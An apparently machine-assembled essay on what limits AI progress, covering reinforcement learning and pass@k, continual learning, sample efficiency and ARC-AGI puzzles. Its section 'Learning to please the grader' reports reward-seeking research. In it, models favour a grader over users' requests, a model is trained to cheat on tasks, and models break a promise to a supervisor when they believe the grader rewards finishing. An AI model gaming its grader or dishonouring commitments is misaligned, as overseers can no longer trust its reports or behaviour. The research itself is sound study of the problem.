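If rewards only bring out what a model could already do, a model that fails at a task may have abilities that nobody has trained it to use. If rewards can create abilities, changing them may take a model further than pretraining did. Researchers have tried to find out which is true using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

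In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a model that has not yet had reinforcement learning has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and no chance of solving the other 10. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 48% |
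| 10 | 36% | 60% |
| 100 | 89% | 60% |

Training has made the model far more reliable, but the model can no longer solve 30 problems that it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models did better when given many. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

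A large k, the number of attempts per problem, can make the original model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 63% of the problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. Luck can't explain the programming results, though, because randomly written code almost never passes its tests.

It can also be misleading to say that a model could "already" do something before training. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 97%, it will succeed more than half the time. The original model could do every step, but it was useless in practice for the whole proof. Because researchers never try a million times, they would record the proof as a new ability. They would credit a five-step proof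 to the original model, which would complete it about once in 32 attempts.

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied problems, including logic puzzles, and it then solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, can also take a model beyond what the original could do.

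The findings are compatible. A short training run on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes a model more reliable, while a longer or better-ordered run can combine steps the model already knows into methods that the original would almost never have produced. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore probably applies to the training runs of early 2025, not to reinforcement learning in general. A low limit is also hard to believe in because models have since proved open mathematical problems. Both results somewhat support the resource-limit view, because the network stayed the same throughout. But neither study shows that reward can teach a skill if the model never succeeds at any part of it.

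### Learning to please the grader

Rewards can also change what a model is trying to do. In one OpenAI test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

To measure this tendency, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). One copy learned that its grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 40 percentage points. A model that ignored its grader and followed the leadership's preference would have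 a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict was instead between users, leadership and an invented EU law, the gaps changed little and stayed close to zero. As a check, they also measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

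The effect extended to honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the job. This belief affected the early version's behaviour much less.

This is good evidence that incentives shape behaviour separately from ability, although it comes from one training run and from versions that OpenAI never released. It also makes claim (c) less reassuring than it seems. If a model fails because of a bad reward, a developer can replace it with a better reward, but a model that has learned to look for its grader may exploit any mistakes in the new one too.

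### When nobody can check the answer

Incentives should matter most where a good answer is hard to recognise. For example, a program can't check whether a research project is worth doing the way it can check a sum. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests that kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The model being tested is given two proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

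The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, although both were among the best models at long practical tasks. Almost every model tested scored close enough to 50% that luck could explain the result.

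With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the ranking of the models means little. The human figure also needs caution, because the test consists of cases that people found clear. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they felt strongly about afterwards, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research. Even so, models that can do a skilled programmer's work for hours should have agreed with people on more of these pairs.

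The incentive explanation is that developers have had few scored examples of good research judgement to train on, so models have improved much less at it than at what developers could score. That fits the contrast between Opus 5's strength at long practical tasks and its near-chance score on this test. Baig and colleagues found signs that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it had been set. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. Most training rewards answering the question set, so this looks like a habit that different training could correct.

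Limited resources might explain the results, since the test allowed little effort. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable had written very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. If those limits are the problem, scores should rise with more time and a search engine.

A defender of the missing-mechanism view would say that researchers acquire judgement by spending months on projects and seeing which ones fail. A model with fixed weights never sees how its own projects turn out, or can't retain what it learns if it does. On this account, training on experts' choices would teach a model to imitate their tastes, and it would fail again when the field changed.

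A developer could test these explanations by training one network on several thousand expert judgements, then trying it on proposals from a field left out of its training. A score near 77% would favour the incentives explanation, and a score near 50% would favour a missing mechanism. But a model rewarded for experts' approval may learn to write and pick proposals that experts like, whether or not the proposals are good. Scoring by results is also difficult. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, which they did badly, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

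### What companies choose to train

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who helped introduce the term AGI, says that commercial work steers the field away from general intelligence. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Voss and Mladjan Jovanovic argue that almost everyone builds narrow systems, and that research aimed directly at machines that learn and reason as people do has received little funding. A company can sell a better programming assistant this year, while a new way of learning may take a decade to develop and still fail.

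The complaint is less convincing about today's leading companies than about the industry of twenty years ago. A system that could learn any job would be worth far more than a programming assistant, and investors are paying enormous sums hoping to get one. Commercial pressure also broadens models' abilities where customers want it. Google's models used to be weak at computer tasks, but Argon scored 57% on a test of them, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also scored 78% on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, the test of office processes. That version may be easier than the one on which Astra scored 41.4%, but the result suggests that weakness at office work is not permanent.

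Voss's argument is stronger for abilities that customers can't easily compare. Artificial Analysis' index gives half its weight to programming and office work, so a company that wants to lead the index knows to train those skills. None of the index's nine tests measures whether a model still has a skill a week after learning it on the job.

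## Can current systems learn after training ends?

Continual learning means lasting change in knowledge or skill from experience after the main training has ended. A model that learned a skill at work and still had it a week later would be an example. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the Hendrycks measure. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often put continual learning first when they list what is still missing for AGI.

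Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. The model's training ended before the change, so the new rule has to reach it in some other way:

- The shop can put the rule in the context window, where it lasts until the conversation ends.
- The model can write the rule in a file of notes, which software loads at the start of every later conversation.
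- Software can search the shop's documents and copy the relevant passage into the context window. Engineers call this retrieval.
- The developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the new rule.

Only fine-tuning changes the weights. The other methods change what the model reads and leave the model itself exactly as it was.

### Why new training damages old skills

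Suppose a model has only two weights, both set to 5. It answers an old question by adding the weights, which correctly gives 10. It answers a new question with the first weight alone, and the right answer to that is 1. Training on the new question lowers the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 5. The model now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has dropped from 10 to 6. Weights of 1 and 9 would answer both correctly, but the new question doesn't use the second weight, so training on it alone doesn't raise that weight to 9.

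Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. In the example, a developer could prevent it by training on both questions in turn, which gradually moves the weights to 1 and 9. The developer could also freeze both weights and add a third, with a value of −4, that is used only for the new question. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, supports both approaches. It found that giving the training program access to old data is the most reliable remedy, and that changing a few weights causes less forgetting than changing them all.

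Making a model larger may not reduce forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that updates a model's weights from feedback during use, cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. But the lost knowledge is sometimes still in the model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after facts were written into a model one after another, some that it no longer produced were still detectable in its probabilities. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that retraining only a network's output layers can recover earlier tasks fairly easily, so forgetting may not be a fundamental obstacle. It also describes the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning anything new.

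Rich Sutton goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. His opinion is informed, but he has a stake in it because he co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning.

Developers might keep released models fixed even if the technical problem were completely solved. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, not the computing time. Safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights. If the paper is right, weights stay fixed partly because developers have an incentive not to change them, as we would expect if claim (c) is true.

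### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by people, and people go on learning all their lives. It's tempting to think that a good enough imitation would go on learning too. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that it wouldn't, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*:

1. A system that really keeps learning has a rule for choosing actions and a rule for permanently changing its weights. Byrnes's examples are AlphaZero, programs that teach themselves Atari games, and the human brain.
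2. Suppose a transformer watches one of these programs improve at the game Breakout over a million rounds, and learns to predict its moves.
3. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights.
4. To go on imitating the program, the transformer would have to work out from its context alone what the program becomes after millions of changes to its own weights.
5. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do that, because it considers every possible program, including the one it is watching. A transformer can only settle on the nearest thing a transformer can do.
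6. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of weight changes lead is to make them. A system that makes them is running a learning algorithm, so its improvement doesn't come from imitation.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on frozen weights. If the transformer could change its weights as it played, it wouldn't have to fit all that learning into its context, and the argument would no longer apply. Byrnes accepts this and leaves open whether someone could build a language model that keeps learning. The argument is only about where lasting improvement could come from, and Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

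Step 4 is hard for a transformer because each weight change builds on the previous ones. A commenter on the post points out that in one pass, a transformer can carry out at most about as many successive updates as it has layers, so a 100-layer model could make around 100, not millions. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof implies that a long enough chain of thought would remove this limit in principle, by letting the transformer carry out another system's learning algorithm line by line. Byrnes concedes that a language model could emulate any computer this way, without understanding what it was computing, but considers it unrealistic. The argument is therefore about what is practical, which experiments could settle.

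Byrnes suggests a test in which the imitator sees only the early part of another program's training, while that program still plays badly. The question is whether the imitator goes on to play better than anything it has seen. A commenter thought a published graph already showed an imitator doing this, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably seen the later, better play as well.

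### A textbook in the context window

To show why context is no substitute for changing weights, Byrnes imagines a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the book. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student can learn these ideas in order over weeks because her brain changes as she studies. The model's weights stay fixed, so for each new token it has to get from unfamiliar words to eigenvectors in a single pass through its layers.

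One commenter answers that the model could write explanations suited to itself and use them to understand the next idea more quickly. A transformer also stores the intermediate results it computed for earlier tokens, and the commenter thinks this store could do the same job as updated weights. Byrnes replies that a good textbook already contains good explanations, so the model's notes would only be more of the same kind of text. The stored results are also limited, because each layer can use only what earlier layers produced.

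Byrnes is right about that limit, but the claim that no possible text could teach the model is very strong, and nobody has tested it. A model that knew plenty of other mathematics might need only a few new steps.

The first version of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. Even at five tokens a line, that is 87 million tokens, so most of the proof must have been outside a context window of a few million tokens at any one time. This is workable because in Lean a later step can use an earlier result without anyone following its proof again. Outside memory can therefore support extremely long work when each stored piece is safe to use as it stands. The proof doesn't refute Byrnes, because a half-understood concept isn't safe to use that way.

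### Patel's argument about jobs

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, came to a similar view by trying to use models for work. In June 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for producing the show, and had found it hard to get humanlike labour out of the models.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. Patel thinks this misses that workers are valuable because nobody has to build "schleppy training loops" for every small part of their job. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and tomorrow's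 task will be different. If an engineer spent 40 hours building a training set for a task that takes ten minutes a day, it would take 240 working days to save that much time, and the laboratory might have changed how it prepares slides by then.

Patel also sees a contradiction in AI companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. One objection is that an AI company might reasonably teach a model Excel once instead of having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs also need a great deal of knowledge specific to one company.

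The economic part of the argument has held up less well. Patel thought low revenue showed that AI models lacked important abilities, and expected them to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion with models whose weights don't change during use. That is still a small fraction of the tens of trillions that knowledge workers earn, but fixed weights have evidently limited sales less than Patel expected.

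### Would a long enough memory do?

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, replied to Dwarkesh Patel that continual learning is a systems problem, which memory features and more context will solve. Patel makes a good case for this view in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, and if six months of experience could fit in the context window, perhaps nobody would need to change the model's weights.

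Someone who reads 200 words a minute for 2,000 hours gets through 24 million words in a year, or about 32 million tokens.

| Context window | Share of a year's reading | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 3% | 8 |
| 2 million tokens | 6% | 16 |
| 10 million tokens | 31% | 78 |
| 32 million tokens | 100% | 250 |

TBPN Digest's *Why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), which summarizes an interview with Patel, assumes that any expansion of the context window would start from 2 million tokens. A window of that size holds about three weeks of reading. Workers also watch and listen, and Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a working year of video would take 2 billion.

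Storage is another problem. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context. A year's reading would take about 10 terabytes, roughly 70 times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs compress the stored data, but the total still grows as the model reads more.

However, people don't remember every word they read, and a model doesn't need to either. It could keep notes in its context window even though the full text wouldn't fit. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a million-token window. Each task uses 500,000 tokens and leaves 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes would fill the other half of the window after 50 days, around the time the developer might release a new model. At the same rate of compression, a year's reading would shrink to 64,000 tokens, which would fit easily.

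Notes may not convey skill. Patel imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner. However good the notes are, the second student still can't play. *Prosaic Continual Learning* largely agrees, predicting that notes will give a model the right information but that real gains in intelligence will come only with the next model.

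Another reply is that a model with enough skill from training has little left to learn. Byrnes accepts a version of this for programming, because someone who had read two billion lines of code (about a century of reading day and night) could do an eight-hour task by combining things they already knew. A commenter concludes that AI research might need little new learning either, because its main concepts are already well developed. This reply is strong for mathematics and software, but much weaker for facts that no training text contains, such as which supplier always sends its invoices late.

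Learning could also happen across many copies of a model. A reader of Patel's December essay suggests that a large group of AI agents could notice a skill they lacked, build the training for it and update the model. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies it could still learn faster. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, already does something like this on a small scale, learning from more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same thing from all of them, which is what edits people accept, so the same method wouldn't help with a job that only one company has.

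### Testing whether experience helps

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models improve with experience. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading names and inconsistent price formats. The model can make up to 15 searches per question and scores higher if it makes fewer, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

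Each system ran twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with notes instead of the full history. A common failure was holding on to an early mistake despite feedback that the answers were wrong.

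Models do learn from context, though the ones tested captured only about a quarter of what was available. Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves memories automatically, gained 20.2%, against 20.1% for plain context. The tasks were also short, with tens of problems each, which favours keeping everything in context. None of the systems changed the model's weights.

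*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used newer models and longer jobs. Working professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same role. In one, an engineer's team reviews an old chip design, diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes a notice for customers. A system must pass each assignment to reach the next. The weights stay fixed, but the software keeps notes and learned procedures from one task to the next. With feedback and one chance to revise, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

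Strict marking, rather than poor learning, may explain much of these low scores. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and a system that misses any one of them fails. A system that met each requirement 98% of the time would pass only 58% of assignments, even if it forgot nothing. According to the paper, measuring the contribution of retained knowledge would take a second run in which the software's memory is wiped before each task. The results do show that the surrounding software matters, since the same six models passed 28% of assignments on average with one agent program and 17% with another.

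### Writing experience into the weights

Google researchers have tried to let a model move information from its context into its weights. Their paper *Nested Learning* (2025) introduced Hope, a design in which different blocks of the network update at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, the context changes with every token and the weights never change after training. Hope adds blocks that update at speeds between these two, so that one block might update ten times for each update of the next.

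In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) added a phase in which the model receives no new input. Before a fast block updates and loses the information it holds, the system adds a small set of new weights to a slower block. It trains only these weights, to make the changed model's predictions match the old model's. This is the same remedy as adding a third weight, but on a much larger scale. In a further stage, which they call dreaming, the model generates its own training data and learns to produce data that improves its performance.

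Researchers tested the transfer step on models with 3 and 8 billion weights, which had to sort texts into categories introduced in stages. It did better than context alone and better than an older method that protects important weights from change. This is good evidence that the transfer works on a simple task, but sorting texts is much simpler than learning a job. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static.

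Patel favours a related method called self-distillation. After a long session, the developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without the session in its context as it would make with the session included. The model then keeps what it learned in the session without memorising the transcript.

No single method is likely to be enough. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compressed context on streams of new subjects and changing facts. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. Some changes needed new weights, while outside software could handle others. Besides forgetting, fine-tuned models can also struggle to generalise from what they learn. Han and McClelland gave people and models the same new material in *Humans learn proactively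 in ways that language models don’t*, and people generalised from it well while fine-tuned models largely failed to.

Under the convention used for the notebook, a longer context window counts as a resource, and so do extra notes if the model already writes and uses them well. Changing weights during use counts as a new mechanism, because deployed systems lack a way to choose what to keep and store it without damaging what they already know. The missing-mechanism view is therefore right about the models people use today. But the experiments so far build this mechanism from familiar parts, including gradient descent and extra weights, and self-distillation doesn't change the transformer architecture.

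The answer also depends on what counts as the system. If it includes a developer that retrains the model on users' feedback every few months, then the system already learns after training ends, but slowly. Patel expects gradual progress, with human-level continual learning arriving perhaps five to ten years after December 2025.

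## Why do people learn from so much less data?

A model that could update its weights on the job would still have to learn from whatever data the job provides, which might be a few hundred invoices or one laboratory's slides. New employees can learn the work from that little. Sample efficiency is how few examples or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people seem far more sample-efficient than language models.

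*AI Learning Efficiency*, a post that doubts larger language models will lead to AGI, estimates an upper limit on how many words a child hears. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard 105 million by the age of four, though the post estimates that the true figure is at least ten times lower. At the same rate, a 13-year-old would have heard about 340 million words. Reading for an hour a day from the age of eight would add only about 22 million. Large models now train on 10 trillion tokens or more, which is about 7.5 trillion words, or 20,000 times as many as the 13-year-old's total. If children hear a tenth as much as the upper limit, the ratio is closer to 200,000.

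These ratios exaggerate the gap, because the model also learns organic chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages. Nobody knows how much text a model would need if it only had to do what a 13-year-old can do.

Driving is another popular comparison. A teenager can learn in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have driven for millions of hours. But Waymo's cars keep driving to carry passengers and find rare dangers, so their total is more than they needed to learn to drive. The teenager also starts lessons with 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do.

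### Does slow learning count as intelligence?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs play a game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data or build it in by hand.

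*AI Learning Efficiency* concludes that a system that learns badly can have only narrow intelligence, however many things it can do. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, is a good example. It imitated human games and then practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had 23 years of practice. AlphaStar might well win a match of five games, but over a hundred games a strong player could find its habits and exploit them, while AlphaStar would keep playing the same way.

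This is a strong argument about jobs that change or leave few records. It is a weaker argument about what "intelligence" means, because slow learning can lead to the same skill as fast learning, as with Chen and colleagues' two chess masters. It also doesn't specify whether to measure a model's learning speed during training or afterwards. A model needs trillions of tokens to learn English in training, but if a user defines an invented word once in a prompt, the model can use it correctly in the next sentence.

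### Short lives, small brains and narrow communication

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that people had to become fast learners. He explains much of human intelligence as a result of three limits.

The most obvious limit is time. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have lived long enough to learn. A person reading aloud without a pause would need more than 5,000 years to get through the text OpenAI collected for GPT-3. Since people can't get more data, they need good inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. For example, a toddler who hears "rabbit" while an adult points at one takes the word to mean the whole animal, not its left ear.

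People also have only one brain each, so they break problems into parts. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the shortest path in a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a booklet.

Finally, nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths thinks this is why people teach, write and divide up work. An AI company can copy a trained model as often as it likes and pool the data from thousands of copies.

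Griffiths concludes that machines without these limits may be intelligent in a different way. On this view, a model's need for so much data isn't a defect, because nothing forced its developers to reduce it. The limits plausibly explain why fast learning was useful to people, but they can't fully explain why people have it. Griffiths accepts that other animals face the same limits, yet chimpanzees needed ten times as many trials as young children to learn to pick the odd one out.

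Developers are also running into the first of the human limits, limited data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

### What might a child have that a model lacks?

**Inborn knowledge.** Griffiths suggests treating evolution as a kind of pretraining, so that a baby starts with the results of an enormous amount of earlier experience. But those results have to fit in the genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries 2 bits, and the total is about 775 megabytes. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, about 20 times as much as the genome, and one with a trillion weights takes up about 2,600 times as much. Genes must also describe the liver and the immune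 system. A baby learns whichever language it hears, so its genes can't contain any language's vocabulary. *AI Learning Efficiency* infers that people inherit a better ability to learn and very little stored language.

The conclusion is probably right, but the point about size is the weaker half of the argument. Engineers can compress a billion-weight model to about 500 megabytes and it will still write fluent sentences, and a useful bias may take up almost no space. The genome is too small to hold a large model's knowledge, but it has plenty of room for a good learning rule and some useful expectations.

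One possible explanation is that children also learn by seeing and touching the things people talk about. By the age of 13, a child has been awake for at least 57,000 hours. At Patel's rate of a million tokens per hour of video, that is 57 billion tokens, about 1/175 of the 10 trillion tokens of text used to train a large model. But if the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 400 terabytes, ten times the size of that text in bytes. Much of this visual data is repetitive, and there is no agreed way to discount the repetition.

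Blind children are better evidence, because they receive no visual data yet learn to talk with at most a modest delay. So sight can't explain why children need to hear so little speech to learn a language, though it may well explain why teenagers learn to drive so quickly.

Griffiths notes that people choose their own data whenever they can, and pretraining gives a model no such choice. Choosing can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find the lowest of 1,000 settings at which a machine overheats. Someone who picks each test to halve the remaining range needs 10 tests. Someone who watches other people use the machine at random settings will probably need more than 1,000 observations to be sure. This difference could explain a large part of the data gap for practical skills. The explanation is less convincing for language, because a baby has little control over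 what adults say.

**A better learning rule.** The brain may extract more from each example than gradient descent does. Han and McClelland's experiment offers some evidence for this, because people generalised from new material while fine-tuned models learned it without generalising in the same way. But nobody has identified the brain's rule, and the case for it rests mostly on the other explanations, which seem too small to account for the difference. One way to test the idea is to give gradient descent far more computation and see how much more it extracts from the same data.

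### Can computation replace data?

Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, an amount a child might hear. They set no limit on computation. The usual ways to use more computation are to enlarge the model and to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrink fast. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, too many passes or too large a model made predictions worse, because the model began to memorise its text. The best loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

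Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, did much better. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so the model keeps only patterns that the text repeatedly reinforces. With enough weight decay, about 30 times the usual amount for the largest models, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Ensembling means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions, which helps because each model picks up different features. As both the number and size of the models increased, the estimated limit fell to 3.17. The typical probability of the right token rises from 2.4% at a loss of 3.75 to 4.2% at 3.17.

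To express this as a saving in data, the researchers worked out how much text the usual recipe would need for the same loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives their formula for that recipe:

L(D) = 1.30 / D^0.23 + 1.89,

where D is the number of tokens in billions. Setting L to 3.17 gives D ≈ 1.07, or a little over five times the 200 million they had. Their own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 5.17. That is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models, but five real models with 1.4 billion weights each already achieved a factor of 3.75. The final system needn't be large, either. When they trained one small model on the output of eight, it kept 83% of the improvement.

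The paper's most striking result is a 17.5-fold saving in data. The researchers further trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison favors the ensemble because the single model used its original training settings, which the researchers had found they could improve. Llama had also been trained on trillions of tokens beforehand.

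In theory, more computation should make up for less data. AIXI learns from very little because it weighs every possible explanation of what it has seen, and an ensemble of models is a crude step in that direction. *q0* (2026) makes this connection explicitly. It proposes making hundreds of passes over a fixed text to produce a varied population of models, then combining their predictions.

A factor of five is still tiny compared with 20,000. The gain looks better when measured by loss. If the formula held up to 10 trillion tokens, the usual recipe would reach a loss of about 2.05, and unlimited computation on 200 million tokens would achieve about a third of that improvement. But the researchers tested no more than 1.6 billion tokens, so the extrapolation is very rough.

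Design changes can also save data. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a modified one and reports that, for models with under a billion weights, the modified one needs 16% to 41% less unique text. At the top of that range, the ordinary transformer needs about 1.7 times as much text as the modified one. So far, computation and new designs can each replace some data, but neither brings models close to learning from as little as a child does. This fits the weak form of the missing-mechanism view, though nobody has published the result of spending a leading laboratory's whole budget on training a model with a child's worth of words.

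### Puzzles with three examples

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test, in 2019, to measure learning from a handful of examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns. Here is a simplified puzzle with one row, in which letters are colours, # is grey and a dot is black:

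| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R . # # # .` | `. . R R R .` |
| Example 2 | `. # # . . B` | `. B B . . .` |
| Test | `# # # # . G` | ? |

The grey bar takes the colour of the lone square, and the square disappears, so the answer is `G G G G . .`. Most people see this at once because they treat the bar as one object. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas like this about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier answers doesn't help.

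People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer immediately have always done badly, and according to the report they still did in March 2026, after an enormous increase in scale. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, or roughly $3,400 a puzzle at the same rate. o3's training data included the public practice puzzles.

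Critics of scale could point to the Tiny Recursive Model, which in 2025 solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million weights. It runs the same two layers repeatedly to revise a draft answer. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched the first score with a small, fairly ordinary transformer trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The recursion may therefore have mattered less than the training, which used only ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles.

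CompressARC trained a new network on each puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of it. ARC Prize reports that it solved 20–34% of the puzzles in the benchmark's first version with no other data. Gradient descent can evidently learn from three examples if the system's design favours the right kind of answer. However, none of these small systems can do anything else, so they learn efficiently only within a very narrow range of tasks.

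### The second version falls

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. ARC Prize tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that all were solvable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle. Contestants must run their systems offline on limited hardware.

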